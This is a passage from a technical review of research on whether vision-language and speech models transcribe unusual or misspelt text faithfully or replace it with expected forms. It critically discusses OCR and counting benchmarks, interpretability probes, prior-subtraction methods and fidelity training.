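| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.73 | 2.45 | 3.37 | 23.99 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.35 | 2.18 | 3.00 | 27.35 | 0.8 |
| LightOnOCR-2 1B (OCR) | 0.36 | 1.66 | 1.96 | 53.69 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.68 | 2.90 | 3.92 | 30.25 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.40 | 2.93 | 3.95 | 31.33 | 1.2 |
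| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.84 | 4.03 | 5.54 | 35.45 | 2.0 |
| olmOCR-2 7B (OCR) | 0.42 | 3.76 | 4.81 | 58.63 | 2.8 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.40 | 46.37 | 4.8 |

The paper sometimes describes the figures in the fifth column as shares of altered words, which makes rewriting look far more common than it was. olmOCR-2 copied more than 95% of the scrambled words correctly and restored fewer than 3%. The estimates in the last column are rough because the published figures may not treat skipped words the same way.

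Most of the extra errors were in words that hadn't been scrambled. An average English page had about 44 scrambled words and 555 untouched ones, and Qwen3-VL 4B got roughly 2 scrambled words and 16 untouched ones wrong. Its error rate on untouched words was 7.3 times its rate on a clean page, and olmOCR-2's was about nine times its own clean-page rate. Untouched words already have their usual spelling, so a tendency to restore usual spellings can't explain these errors.

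The team suggests that the rewriting and the spread of errors to untouched words share a mechanism, because Qwen3.5 4B showed a lot of both and Gemini 3 Flash showed little of either. But LightOnOCR-2 restored twice the share of words that Qwen3.5 did and made fewer errors on untouched text. The paper doesn't report what the errors on untouched words looked like, so the rise in word error rate is mostly evidence that unusual text disrupts these models, for reasons still unknown.

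### Does a stronger prior explain the ranking?

The team argues that the order of the three groups follows the strength of their language priors. It assumed, without measuring them, that general models have strong priors, OCR specialists weaker ones and traditional systems almost none. But the two models with the highest shares of restored words, olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR-2, are both OCR specialists, while Gemini 3 Flash is a general model and restored nothing. The order also does not hold in Chinese, where the error rate of Qwen3-VL 4B fell slightly on altered pages and Tesseract's rose.

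Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, but Qwen3.5 got five times as many scrambled words wrong. A model can score well on clean text by recognising whole words without checking each letter, so equal scores on clean pages don't imply equally good reading. About 52% of Qwen3.5's errors on scrambled words were within two character edits of the printed string but weren't the original word. These look like ordinary misreadings, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen3.5 overrides what it reads.

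The larger of the two Gemma 4 models, E4B, got fewer scrambled words wrong than E2B, and a smaller share of its errors were restorations, so this pair doesn't suggest that more capable models restore more. Among Qwen models, the trend isn't steady. In a separate run with five sizes of Qwen3.5, the word error rate on clean pages fell from 0.39% at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.17% at 27 billion. Scrambling raised the error rate by 1.80 percentage points for the smallest model, 0.97 for the 2B model, and between 1.44 and 1.64 for the three larger ones. The larger models were therefore no less sensitive to misspellings than the 2B model, even though they read clean text better.

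FaithC4 also seems to contradict the CHAOS-Bench results on altered academic pages. DeepSeek-OCR 2 and MinerU2.5-Pro each kept only about 6% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench but copied 94% and 99% of the scrambled words in FaithC4. One possible reason is that FaithC4 alters dozens of words per page instead of two or three, so the rest of the page gives less support to the usual spelling. CHAOS-Bench also makes smaller changes to each word, which leaves the usual spelling easier to recognise, and its pages have more complicated layouts. Varying the number of altered words on the same pages would show how much that number matters.

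Models can also fail on strings that have no usual spelling. The team tested models on 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. When small vision-language models read the pages directly, the typical score for extracting the codes was 68.6%. When an OCR system transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the codes from its text, the typical score was 93.5%. The two methods also used different models to find the codes, so reading alone may not explain the gap. Still, there is no plausible word for a model to restore in these codes, so the errors must have some other source.

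### Inside Qwen3-VL

The same team looked inside Qwen3-VL 4B for the point at which rewriting begins. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model what it was, then repeated the question with the word altered. The model gave the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of visual substitutions, but never for random strings. For each question, they recorded two things at intervals through the model's 36 layers:

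- how much attention the model paid to the highlighted word, meaning how much weight it gave to that part of the image as it began its answer
- how similar the model's internal representation was to the one produced by the unaltered word, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction

Scrambling a word roughly doubled attention to the highlighted part of the image in one early layer and one late layer, but reduced it in some layers between them. The representations of the original and altered words were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. By the last layer, their similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random strings.

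The team then divided the 409 scrambled words in this analysis into quarters by how similar each was to the original word in the model's last layer. Of the 20 words that the model restored, 19 were in the most similar quarter. The paper gives the rewriting rate in that quarter as 4.66%, but this is 19 out of all 409 words. The rate within the quarter was about 19%. The team concludes that the model detects the alteration but fails to act on it, and that it rewrites a word when the alteration hardly changes the model's internal representation of that word.

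The attention result doesn't establish the first part of this conclusion. The increase is an average over all scrambled words, and the model copied 69% of them exactly. In the quarter with most of the rewriting, attention to the word was lower than in the other three quarters. So the model may have detected the alterations it copied but not the ones it corrected.

The similarity result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The team measured similarity at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. If the model is about to write "problem" in both cases, its last layer should be in a similar state in both. A model that missed the misspelling would show the same pattern as one that detected and corrected it, so the correlation between the last layer's state and the answer doesn't show which of these happened.

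A better test would check whether the image tokens for the restored words still distinguish the misspelling from the usual spelling. Telling two Qwen models to copy exactly partly worked, which is also better evidence of overriding, because an instruction adds no visual detail.

Qwen3-VL restored 7.6% to 10.0% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven and none of those with eight or more. Scrambling moves more letters in a long word, so less of its usual form survives. SceneFaith makes small edits whatever the word's length, so a long word keeps most of its spelling and could well be easier to "correct" than a short one. The two tests could therefore show opposite trends with length without contradicting each other.

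### Greek and Arabic editions

*Reading or Guessing?* measures more directly how much each word in a transcription depends on the image. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues tested five open vision-language models and two traditional systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they scrambled characters in newly rendered text, the vision-language models' character error rates rose by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic. The traditional systems' error rates rose by 3 to 6 points in both languages.

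As with FaithC4, accuracy on real pages did not predict how much scrambling would raise a model's error rate. LightOnOCR, a vision-language model, and Kraken, a traditional system trained on similar books, both had a median character error rate of 4.1% on the Greek scans. Scrambling added 12.6 points to LightOnOCR's rate and 2.8 to Kraken's. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the larger model was less affected. The 2B model's error rate rose by 42 points in Greek and 26 in Arabic, compared with 17 and 11 for the 8B model.

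Shuffling whole words made much less difference, with rises of at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. Models have expectations about word order too, but in this test they rarely overrode words that they could recognise. The larger effect of scrambled characters may therefore come partly from difficulty with unfamiliar strings. Karamolegkou and colleagues accept this possibility, and for that reason they also calculated what they call image gain. In simplified form, for each token in the output:

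image gain = log P(token | image and preceding text) − log P(token | preceding text)

A low image gain means that the model would probably have written the token without seeing the page. If fluent but wrong words come from the model's prior, they should have lower image gain than errors in which the model confused similar letters. In Greek, the fluent wrong words had lower image gain for olmOCR-2 but higher image gain for Qwen3-VL 8B, so the latter's fluent wrong words depended more on the image than its letter confusions did. Qwen3-VL 2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, the fluent wrong words had lower image gain for all three models.

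Different models can therefore produce plausible wrong words for different reasons. Qwen3-VL 8B may often have read part of a Greek word and completed it wrongly, which combines misreading with expectation. A high image gain shows that a token depends strongly on the image, but the token can still be a misreading.

The team also tried two methods that compare a model's predictions with and without the image and favour the tokens that depend on it. Neither method helped in both Greek and Arabic, which suggests that overriding is not the main cause of errors everywhere. M3ID reduced the two Qwen models' median error rates by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. VCD helped in Arabic but made no significant difference in Greek.

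### Extra legs and missing parts

Counting gives clearer evidence than spelling, because researchers can check separately whether a model has the information it needs. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images of familiar things, such as adding a leg to a puma, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

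Perfect scores on the originals don't show that the models could count, since they could have answered from memory. But other results make it unlikely that poor image perception caused most of the errors. Tripling the width of the images raised accuracy by less than three points. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds were right 94% of the time. When they saw it for only a fifth of a second, they were right half the time, and about a third of their answers were the usual number, so people also fall back on expectation when they have barely seen the image.

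Removing the background raised the models' accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of expected answers to 35.12%. For animals, this meant cropping the image to the legs. As with the cropped signs in SceneFaith, this may also have made the parts easier to see.

Vo and colleagues tested whether information about the legs reaches the model, using LLaVA-OneVision, a small model whose language component has 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the numbers the model computes internally. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at three stages and the accuracy of the model's own answers. In the control task, the images show four or five plain rectangles instead of a familiar subject. Guessing would score 50%.

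| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the image encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Classifier after conversion for the language model | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model's own answer | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "4" for almost every five-legged animal, although its last layer still contained enough information to tell most of them apart. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides visual evidence with memorised knowledge.

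The rectangles complicate this conclusion, because the model had no reason to expect four of them and still did only moderately better than chance. Part of the problem is therefore that it can't turn visual information into a count. The classifier also had the advantage of training on more than 5,000 images made for this task. It might have detected traces of editing instead of counting, since an image generator had added the fifth legs. The information was probably present in one small model, but the result doesn't show that the model ever read it as "five".

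Models trained to mark each item they count did much better. Moondream, with 2 billion parameters, counted the legs correctly 74% of the time. Molmo 72B was right about 90% of the time when it marked the legs before answering, and 49% overall. So models can find the extra leg if they go through the legs one at a time. Many of the other models' errors probably come from answering without checking each leg.

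### What CounterCount adds

*CounterCount* tests newer models and uses mostly small counts. On altered images, 39.1% of answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave another wrong number. The wrong answers cluster on the usual count, which suggests that the models answer from expectation, though a model that miscounts by one would often give the usual count too.

Models gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the images with a missing part, compared with 22% to 36% of those with extra parts. A removed ear is probably weaker visual evidence against the usual count than an added one, because it leaves only a gap.

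The expectation comes from recognising the subject in the image, not from its name in the question. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images were altered. Both gains are small compared with the 42-point drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered images.

When models answered correctly, their attention to the counted parts was higher, by 35% in Qwen3-VL 8B and 20% in Gemma 3 4B. To test whether this difference affects the answer, the researchers doubled or tripled the attention weight on those parts in selected components of each model. With the same images, average accuracy across 14 open models rose by 3.3 points and answers with the usual count fell by 4.0 points. Some of the errors must therefore have come from giving too little weight to information the model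 already had. Even this gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so such underweighting accounts for only a small part of the problem.

Results from the counting studies differ on whether larger models give the expected answer more often. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL gave it 52.6% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 67.9% with 72 billion, while its accuracy fell from 16.6% to 13.9%. Mistral's larger Pixtral model also gave the expected answer more often than the smaller one, but its accuracy rose slightly because it made fewer errors of other kinds. In *CounterCount*, the larger models in most open families were more accurate and gave the expected answer less often, with Gemma 3 as the exception. Vo and colleagues' older test includes chessboards, Go boards and optical illusions, and the two studies used models a generation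 apart, so either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Steering a model towards the image

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, changed models' internal states to control whether the models relied on the image or on memory. They edited pictures of everyday objects to show the wrong colour or relative size, such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, either what colour "this" strawberry is or what colour "most" strawberries are.

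The models usually followed the image, even when they should have answered from general knowledge. When they were asked about the object in the picture, they gave its altered colour or size more than 80% of the time. When they were asked what colour most objects of that kind are, their accuracy fell from about 85% with ordinary pictures to between 38% and 47% with altered ones. A prior is evidently not always stronger than the image. An odd colour is much easier to pick up than an extra leg, because colour covers a whole strawberry while a leg is a small part of an animal.

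The team also calculated which answer each layer of the model favoured. When the question was about most strawberries and the picture showed a blue one, support for "red" often grew in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. This is the reverse of "read it and override it", because the expected answer came first and the image then displaced it. If the same happens when models transcribe text, some overwriting may occur because the visual evidence comes too late or is too weak to displace the expected word.

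To push a model towards the image, the researchers used the difference between its internal states for the two questions. At each layer, they calculated:

steering vector = average over all images of (state after the "this" question − state after the "most" question)

They added this vector to the model's state at several layers, starting around the middle of the network, and left the image and question unchanged. They tested each model only on items it had first got wrong. On average, adding the vector changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from what the model expected to what the picture showed.

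This is the strongest evidence that models sometimes have the right answer available and fail to use it. The vector is the same for every picture, so the information that a particular strawberry is blue must already have been inside the model. But the researchers appear to have calculated the vector from the same collection of images that they tested it on. The images also show large objects on white backgrounds, which are very easy to see, so the experiment is little evidence of how models handle a single wrong letter on a crowded page.

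Steering in the other direction, from the image back to general knowledge, worked less well, changing 46% to 57% of colour answers and 28% to 52% of size answers. In these models, clear visual evidence was harder to suppress than a memorised fact.

### When the passage is far away

A model can misread typed text even though it receives the exact tokens, because it still has to find the relevant ones, and that becomes harder in a long document. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B questions that each model always answered the same way from memory. They supplied a passage that either agreed with or contradicted that answer, and surrounded it with growing amounts of irrelevant text.

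Both models followed the passage less often when it contradicted their memory. As the text got longer, they gave the remembered answer more often, and in Llama the gap between agreeing and contradicting passages reached 10 percentage points. The passage and the model's knowledge stayed the same, so the rise must have come from the added text. The score counts only answers that match the passage or the model's memory. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

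Fu and colleagues also tested STRING, a method that changes how a model represents the distance between tokens and needs no further training. It made models better at answering from the supplied text when their memory held a different answer. Some of the models' apparent preference for memory was therefore a failure to retrieve distant text, which is closer to misreading than to overriding. But STRING made answers worse when the supplied text was unhelpful and the model's memory was right.

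## Must fidelity be paid for in fluency or correctness?

A model's expectations cause overwriting, but they also help it read smudged or half-hidden text. A remedy that simply weakens them should therefore make the model preserve more odd words but misread more ordinary ones. STRING had a similar drawback when the supplied text was unhelpful. A remedy can avoid this drawback by giving the model better evidence, or by weakening expectations only where the evidence is strong.

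### How much weight should the prior get?

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so in logarithms it adds them. Putting a weight, λ, on the prior gives a more general scoring rule:

score(text) = log P(input | text) + λ × log P(text)

The model outputs the candidate with the highest score. Setting λ to 1 gives Bayes' rule. At 0 the model's expectations have no effect, and above 1 they get more weight than Bayes' rule gives them. Real models don't have a single parameter like λ, but the formula shows which errors can be fixed by changing the weight on expectations.

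Only the gap between two candidates matters. The table shows three invented cases, in natural logarithms. A positive margin favours the text that is really on the page. (A margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7:1, 4 means about 55:1 and 6 means about 400:1.)

| Invented case | On the page | Rival | Evidence margin | Prior margin | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear odd word | prbolem | problem | +6 | −4 | λ < 1.5 |
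| Blurred ordinary word | problem | prbolem | −1 | +4 | λ > 0.25 |
| Blurred odd word | prbolem | problem | +1 | −4 | λ < 0.25 |

Any weight between 0.25 and 1.5 preserves the clear misprint and also recovers the blurred ordinary word. A model whose weight was lowered from 2 to 1 would stop correcting the clear misprint and still recover the blurred word, so the trade-off is avoidable where the evidence is clear.

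The blurred misprint is different, because the model reads it as "problem" at any weight above 0.25. In both blurred cases the pixels slightly favour "prbolem" and the prior strongly favours "problem". The model has the same information each time, so no rule can get both right. If the prior is accurate, "problem" is about 20 times as likely, and always choosing it produces the fewest errors. But those errors all fall on unusual words, which may be the ones an archivist or a teacher cares about most.

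A single weight can also fail on clear text if some expectations are far stronger than others. Suppose the misprint occurs in a famous quotation and the prior margin against it is 30 instead of 4. The model then preserves the misprint only if λ is below 0.2, which is too low to recover the blurred ordinary word. A prior that extreme is badly calibrated, since people misprint famous quotations fairly often. A better prior, sharper perception of clear text, or a weight that varies from word to word could avoid the problem.

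### Image restoration and translation

A theorem about images makes the same distinction between clear and ambiguous evidence. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018), Blau and Michaeli consider software that restores an image from a blurred or noisy copy. Distortion, D, is the average difference between the restored image and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely restored images, taken together, match the statistics of real ones. The smallest possible mismatch at a given level of distortion is:

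P(D) = min d(real images, restored images), subject to average distortion ≤ D

Here d measures the distance between two probability distributions. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never increases as D increases, so software that is already as good as possible can't reduce one without increasing the other. For common choices of d the curve is also convex, so reducing distortion by a given amount sacrifices the most realism when distortion is already low. But the trade-off disappears if the original can be identified with certainty from the damaged copy, because the software can then return the original exactly.

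The theorem doesn't imply that a model must overwrite its input to be fluent. Real pages contain misprints, so transcriptions that matched their statistics would contain misprints at the usual rate. A model that corrects every misprint produces text that is cleaner than real text, so by this standard it does worse on fluency as well as on fidelity to the page.

Work on translation helps explain why the trade-off is hard to see when comparing models. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024), Lim, Vylomova and colleagues treat accuracy as the probability of the source given the translation, and fluency as the probability of the translation. These correspond to the evidence and the prior in the scoring rule. Across a whole collection of texts, more accurate translations were also more fluent, but among alternative translations of the same passage, more accurate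 ones tended to be less fluent.

Both patterns can hold at once because some passages are easier to translate than others, and easy passages get translations that are good in both respects. Comparisons between models could mislead in the same way. The strongest models often make fewer errors of every kind, which shows that capability can improve both, but not that a particular model can become more faithful without losing fluency or correctness. Blau and Michaeli proved their result, whereas Lim and colleagues observed a correlation, which leaves open how much of the trade-off in translation is unavoidable.

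### What a speech corrector repairs and breaks

Speech recognition provides a direct measurement of the exchange. Many transcription systems pass their output to a language model, which corrects likely mistakes. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted separately the words that such a model repairs and the correct words that it damages:

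fall in word error rate = (repaired words − damaged words + inserted words removed) / words in the reference

Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, corrected transcripts with and without the original audio. Gemini had made some of these transcripts from the audio, and a separate speech recogniser had made the others. The table shows how adding the audio changed the shares of all words that were repaired and damaged, in percentage points. The last two columns show the percentage of error-free transcripts to which Gemini added at least one error.

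| Recordings | Source of transcript | Change in repairs | Change in damage | Broken, no audio | Broken, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | Gemini | −0.15 | −2.83 | 31.9 | 2.6 |
| Russian audiobooks | Gemini | −0.50 | −0.88 | 16.3 | 1.0 |
| English medical dictation | Gemini | −0.74 | −1.72 | 12.8 | 2.3 |
| Synthetic Russian speech | Recogniser | +0.09 | −1.31 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
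| Russian audiobooks | Recogniser | +0.95 | −0.18 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| English medical dictation | Recogniser | +1.25 | −0.71 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

When Gemini corrected its own drafts, having the audio reduced both repairs and damage. This was a favourable trade-off, since Gemini avoided more damage than it lost in repairs on all three collections. When it corrected another system's transcripts, the audio increased repairs and reduced damage. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest the results differed because Gemini had already used the audio to write its own drafts, whereas the audio was new evidence about the other system's transcripts. This fits the scoring rule, in which repairs and damage can both improve with extra evidence but not with a change of weight alone.

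When correcting without the audio, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Given the misspelt drug name "oxyconosol", it wrote "oxycontin", an opioid, when the speaker had said "oxiconazole", an antifungal. With the audio it got both right, but it missed a misspelling in its own draft, "forxa", that it had corrected to "forxiga" without the audio. A general prior is most likely to be wrong about rare terms. In the synthetic recordings, which cover scientific subjects, correction without audio reduced the share of specialist terms that Gemini got right from 69.0% to 66.1%.

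Most of this does not show up in the total word error rate. For Gemini's own medical drafts, adding the audio changed the total by only 0.09 points, although the share of error-free drafts into which Gemini introduced errors fell from 12.8% to 2.3%. Part of the reason is that the reference spells "postoperative" as one word. Gemini joined "post operative" when it had no audio, which matched the reference, but left the words apart when it had the audio. It also transcribed more of the speaker's "uh"s with the audio, and these counted as errors.

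The prompts also differed between the two conditions. For the recogniser's transcripts, the prompt without audio barred Gemini from adding or deleting words, which ruled out some of the repairs it made with audio. The gain in repairs is therefore an upper limit on the audio's effect. The evidence that audio reduced damage is stronger, because the prompts without audio were stricter.

Without audio, the open model Voxtral improved fewer than 4% of its own faulty drafts, compared with about a quarter for Gemini. With audio, Voxtral repaired more words in every comparison but sometimes also did more damage. Even with the recording, OpenAI's GPT Audio raised the recogniser's word error rate by more than eight points on two of the three collections.

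### Telling the model not to correct

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to copy exactly. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* found that this instruction reduced the errors that altered words caused in two Qwen models, but added some errors on clean pages.

How often the instruction pays depends on the mix of pages. The paper reports damage as the rise in word error rate above the clean-page rate. For Qwen3-VL 4B, the instruction reduced the damage from scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 points. Adding each prompt's damage to its own clean-page rate gives the total error:

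| Pages | Ordinary prompt | With instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.29 | 0.66 | +0.37 |
| Scrambled | 2.33 | 1.73 | −0.60 |

The instruction therefore reduces total errors only if the share of scrambled pages is above 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.60), or about 38%. The threshold is about 51% for lookalike letters and 66% for random letters. For Qwen3.5 4B, which lost less on clean pages, the threshold for scrambled words is about 20%. Few real collections have that many pages with 7% of their words scrambled. Someone who cares much more about preserving misspellings than about other errors could reasonably use the instruction well below these thresholds.

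The instruction may not always increase errors on clean pages, though. When the team also switched on Qwen3-VL's reasoning mode, the clean-page error returned to 0.29% and the total error on scrambled pages fell to 1.50%, so the instruction reduced errors on scrambled pages without adding any on clean ones. But the model wrote no reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the difference. For Qwen3.5, the same switch raised the clean-page error from 0.34% to 0.44%. Small changes in how the software presents the prompt may affect errors as much as the instruction does, so it would be sensible to test the exact prompt on a sample of clean pages before using it on a whole archive.

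### Directing attention to the page

Some methods change how a model uses the image while it writes. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *PAR* that models depend less on the image as their output gets longer. A model may therefore start by reading a familiar passage and end up reciting it from memory. Their method, which needs no training, adds structured noise to the signals that encode each token's position. It also detects words that the model predicts too confidently from language alone, and moves attention back to the relevant parts of the image.

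To test for recitation, Yao and colleagues built GlitchText, a set of familiar Chinese and English passages with deliberate errors, printed on a plain background. It scores the errors a model copies separately from those it changes back to the original, so it distinguishes overwriting from other mistakes. They report that PAR cut the character error rate by 12% and that performance on standard benchmarks remained robust.

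The second part of PAR acts only when the model seems overconfident, so it could in principle avoid the harm done by weakening expectations everywhere. But a model is also confident when it reads an ordinary word correctly, and looking at the image again could turn that correct reading into an error. On standard benchmarks, most of the text is clear enough that this probably won't happen.

Shu and colleagues found that the layers of a model that attend most strongly to the text in an image are less likely to favour a plausible but wrong word. Their method first narrows down where the text is, then uses one of these layers to guide the output. Like PAR, it needs no training and is meant to make better use of evidence the model already has.

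Cropping achieves something similar without changing the model. In SceneFaith, it prevented most of Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking's rewriting and reduced answers that were neither literal nor canonical from 8.1% to 5.5%. However, a person or program has to find the text first, and the model has to be called again if the rest of the image matters too.

### Subtracting the prior

A more direct method estimates what the model would answer without the image and subtracts it. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, tested this on CDH-Bench, the collection of six-fingered hands and similar oddities that they had helped to build. For each possible answer to a question, they calculate:

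corrected score = score with the image − k × score without the image

The scores are log probabilities, so if the model followed Bayes' rule exactly, the score with the image would include the full log prior. Subtracting k times the log prior would reduce its weight, λ, from 1 to 1 − k. A k of 0.8 would therefore reduce λ to 0.2.

Their analysis shows why one value of k can't suit every question. Suppose the prior contributes to a model's score with a weight of α, which can vary between questions. Subtraction is certain to recover the answer that the image supports if:

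|k − α| < (evidence lead − other error) / prior difference

The evidence lead is how much more the image supports the right answer than its closest rival. Many values of k work when the lead is large, but k has to be close to α when the lead is small or the prior is strong. In those cases, the ranges of k that work for two questions may not overlap.

Chen and colleagues therefore vary the strength. Their method, Selective Prior Calibration, sets k for each question from 13 features of the scores, such as how sharply the answers with and without the image differ. It then changes the model's answer only if the corrected scores clearly favour another one. They fitted it on 70 pairs of images and tested it on the other 230.

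The table compares it with a fixed k of 0.8 and no check before changing an answer. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first on altered images and then on ordinary ones. A method does more good than harm when the share of altered images is above the break-even share, which is not in the paper.

| Model and questions | Fixed strength | Break-even | Selective | Break-even |
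|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, multiple choice | +10.4 / −2.2 | 17% | +7.8 / +0.4 | none |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, yes or no | +17.4 / −0.9 | 5% | +22.2 / −1.7 | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B, multiple choice | +11.3 / −0.9 | 7% | +7.0 / −0.4 | 5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B, yes or no | +33.0 / −13.9 | 30% | +23.9 / −4.8 | 17% |

The fixed subtraction involves a trade-off, since it always corrects some answers about altered images and spoils some about ordinary ones. The selective method usually gives up part of the gain to avoid most of the loss. It improved accuracy on both kinds of image only for Qwen3-VL on multiple choice, where the 0.4-point gain on ordinary images amounts to one more correct answer. Still, unusual images are rare in most uses, so it matters more that a method breaks even when few images are unusual than that it gains a lot on those images.

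The method also rarely changed answers to other questions. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image, it changed 17 of 9,000 answers. NoLan, the best of the earlier methods in the comparison, changed 572, almost as many for the worse as for the better. VCD, which had helped with Arabic books but not Greek ones, hardly helped here. When the researchers shuffled the scores the model gave without the image among the possible answers, nearly all the gain on multiple choice disappeared, so the method depends on knowing which answer the model expects.

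The yes-or-no results are less reliable than the multiple-choice ones. In the original wording, "no" was usually right for altered images and "yes" for ordinary ones, so a method could score better by making the model more likely to answer "no". Chen and colleagues reworded the questions and reversed the order of the two claims in each. When the model didn't consistently prefer the ordinary answer without the image, the gains mostly vanished or became losses when the order changed. For LLaVA, one wording gave a gain of 41.5 points in one order and a loss of 14.6 in the other.

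The method is hard to apply to transcription, mainly because it needs a fixed list of possible answers and a page doesn't come with one. A program could, however, generate two candidates for each suspicious word, the literal reading and the usual spelling. The method also needs the probabilities of the answers, which many commercial models don't provide, and it scores every candidate twice.

### Training on altered pages

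Training can change both what a model perceives and when it relies on expectations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, trained small Qwen models on 14,400 pages. On two-fifths of the pages, three or four words had one letter changed. The models transcribed each page eight times and learned, through reinforcement learning, to favour their better attempts. On altered pages, half of the reward depended on overall similarity to the correct text and half on the share of altered words copied exactly. A reward for similarity alone, like the one used for HunyuanOCR-1.5, would barely fall when a model corrected an altered word.

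They also added distillation from a teacher, a version of the same model with extra training in copying text. The teacher reads the correct transcription instead of the page image and indicates which token it would write next at each point in the student's attempt. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 2B, in percent. The CHAOS-Bench figure is the share of all altered words that the model preserved.

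| Training | CHAOS-Bench | GlitchText, copied | GlitchText, restored | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 76.5 | 14.9 | 80.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 82.2 | 10.7 | 90.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 | 90.8 |
| With a teacher of fixed strength | 55.5 | 91.3 | 3.1 | 90.9 |
| With a gated and weakening teacher | 59.9 | 93.4 | 3.4 | 91.2 |

Training raised both fidelity and ordinary accuracy. The best model preserved more than three times the share of altered words that MonkeyOCRv2-B, the best specialist on CHAOS-Bench, did. This largely answers the objection that developers would already have faithful models if training could produce them. Few developers seem to have trained directly for fidelity.

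Most of the improvement came from the altered pages and the reward. Reinforcement learning without a teacher accounts for 47 of the 56 points gained on CHAOS-Bench, and the full method adds 8 more. The teacher is also difficult to use well. As the student improved, the teacher's predictions increasingly differed from words the student had copied correctly. By the end of a run without distillation, the teacher's top-ranked token was wrong at 43% of the positions in altered words that the student had copied correctly, even though the teacher's prompt contained the correct text.

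Wang and colleagues therefore switch the teacher off for a page once any of the student's eight attempts scores at least 0.95, and weaken it gradually as the average score rises. The weakening mattered much more than the switch. Recall on CHAOS-Bench was 54.1% without the weakening and 59.3% without the switch. For Qwen3-VL 2B, a teacher of fixed strength reduced recall from 52.6% to 41.7%, while the full method raised it to 56.4%.

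The training pages resemble those in CHAOS-Bench, since both come from academic papers and contain small changes to single words, and this may inflate the results. The model trained without a teacher preserved 98% of the altered words on new pages from the team's own generator but only 51% on CHAOS-Bench, so even a modest change of material made a large difference. The improvement on GlitchText is better evidence that some of the skill transfers, because its passages and layout are quite different from those of the training pages.

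A company could afford this method, but most users could not. The main run took 300 steps on eight H100 graphics processors, with 384 transcriptions per step, and the teacher needed 200,000 examples of its own. After training, reading a page takes no more computation than before, whereas methods that intervene while the model writes add computation to every page.

On a much smaller scale, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B on 300 pairs of images, each pair showing a clear and a blurred version of the same sign. Accuracy on SceneFaith rose from 66.1% to about 83% on the clear images and from 69.8% to about 80% on the blurred versions. Adding reinforcement learning increased overall accuracy by only another half point.

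The right answer to a blurred image seems to have been the usual spelling, not the printed one. The untrained model scored higher on blurred images than on clear ones, although blur had made every model in the main test less literal. It also got both images in a pair right only 42.3% of the time, compared with the 46.1% expected if the two results were unrelated, so success on one image seems to have made failure on the other more likely. If both images had required the same answer, it would probably have got both right more than 46.1% of the time.

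If that reading is correct, the pilot taught the model to copy clear text and to use context when text is blurred, which amounts to varying λ with the evidence. The share of pairs with both answers right rose to 66.6%, so the model improved at both. But the prompts were specific to each task and may have given away which kind of answer was wanted. The training also taught the model to correct misprints when they are blurred, which is a mistake by a strict standard of transcription. Correcting them is right for a shop sign but not for evidence in a trial.

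### Blurred ordinary words

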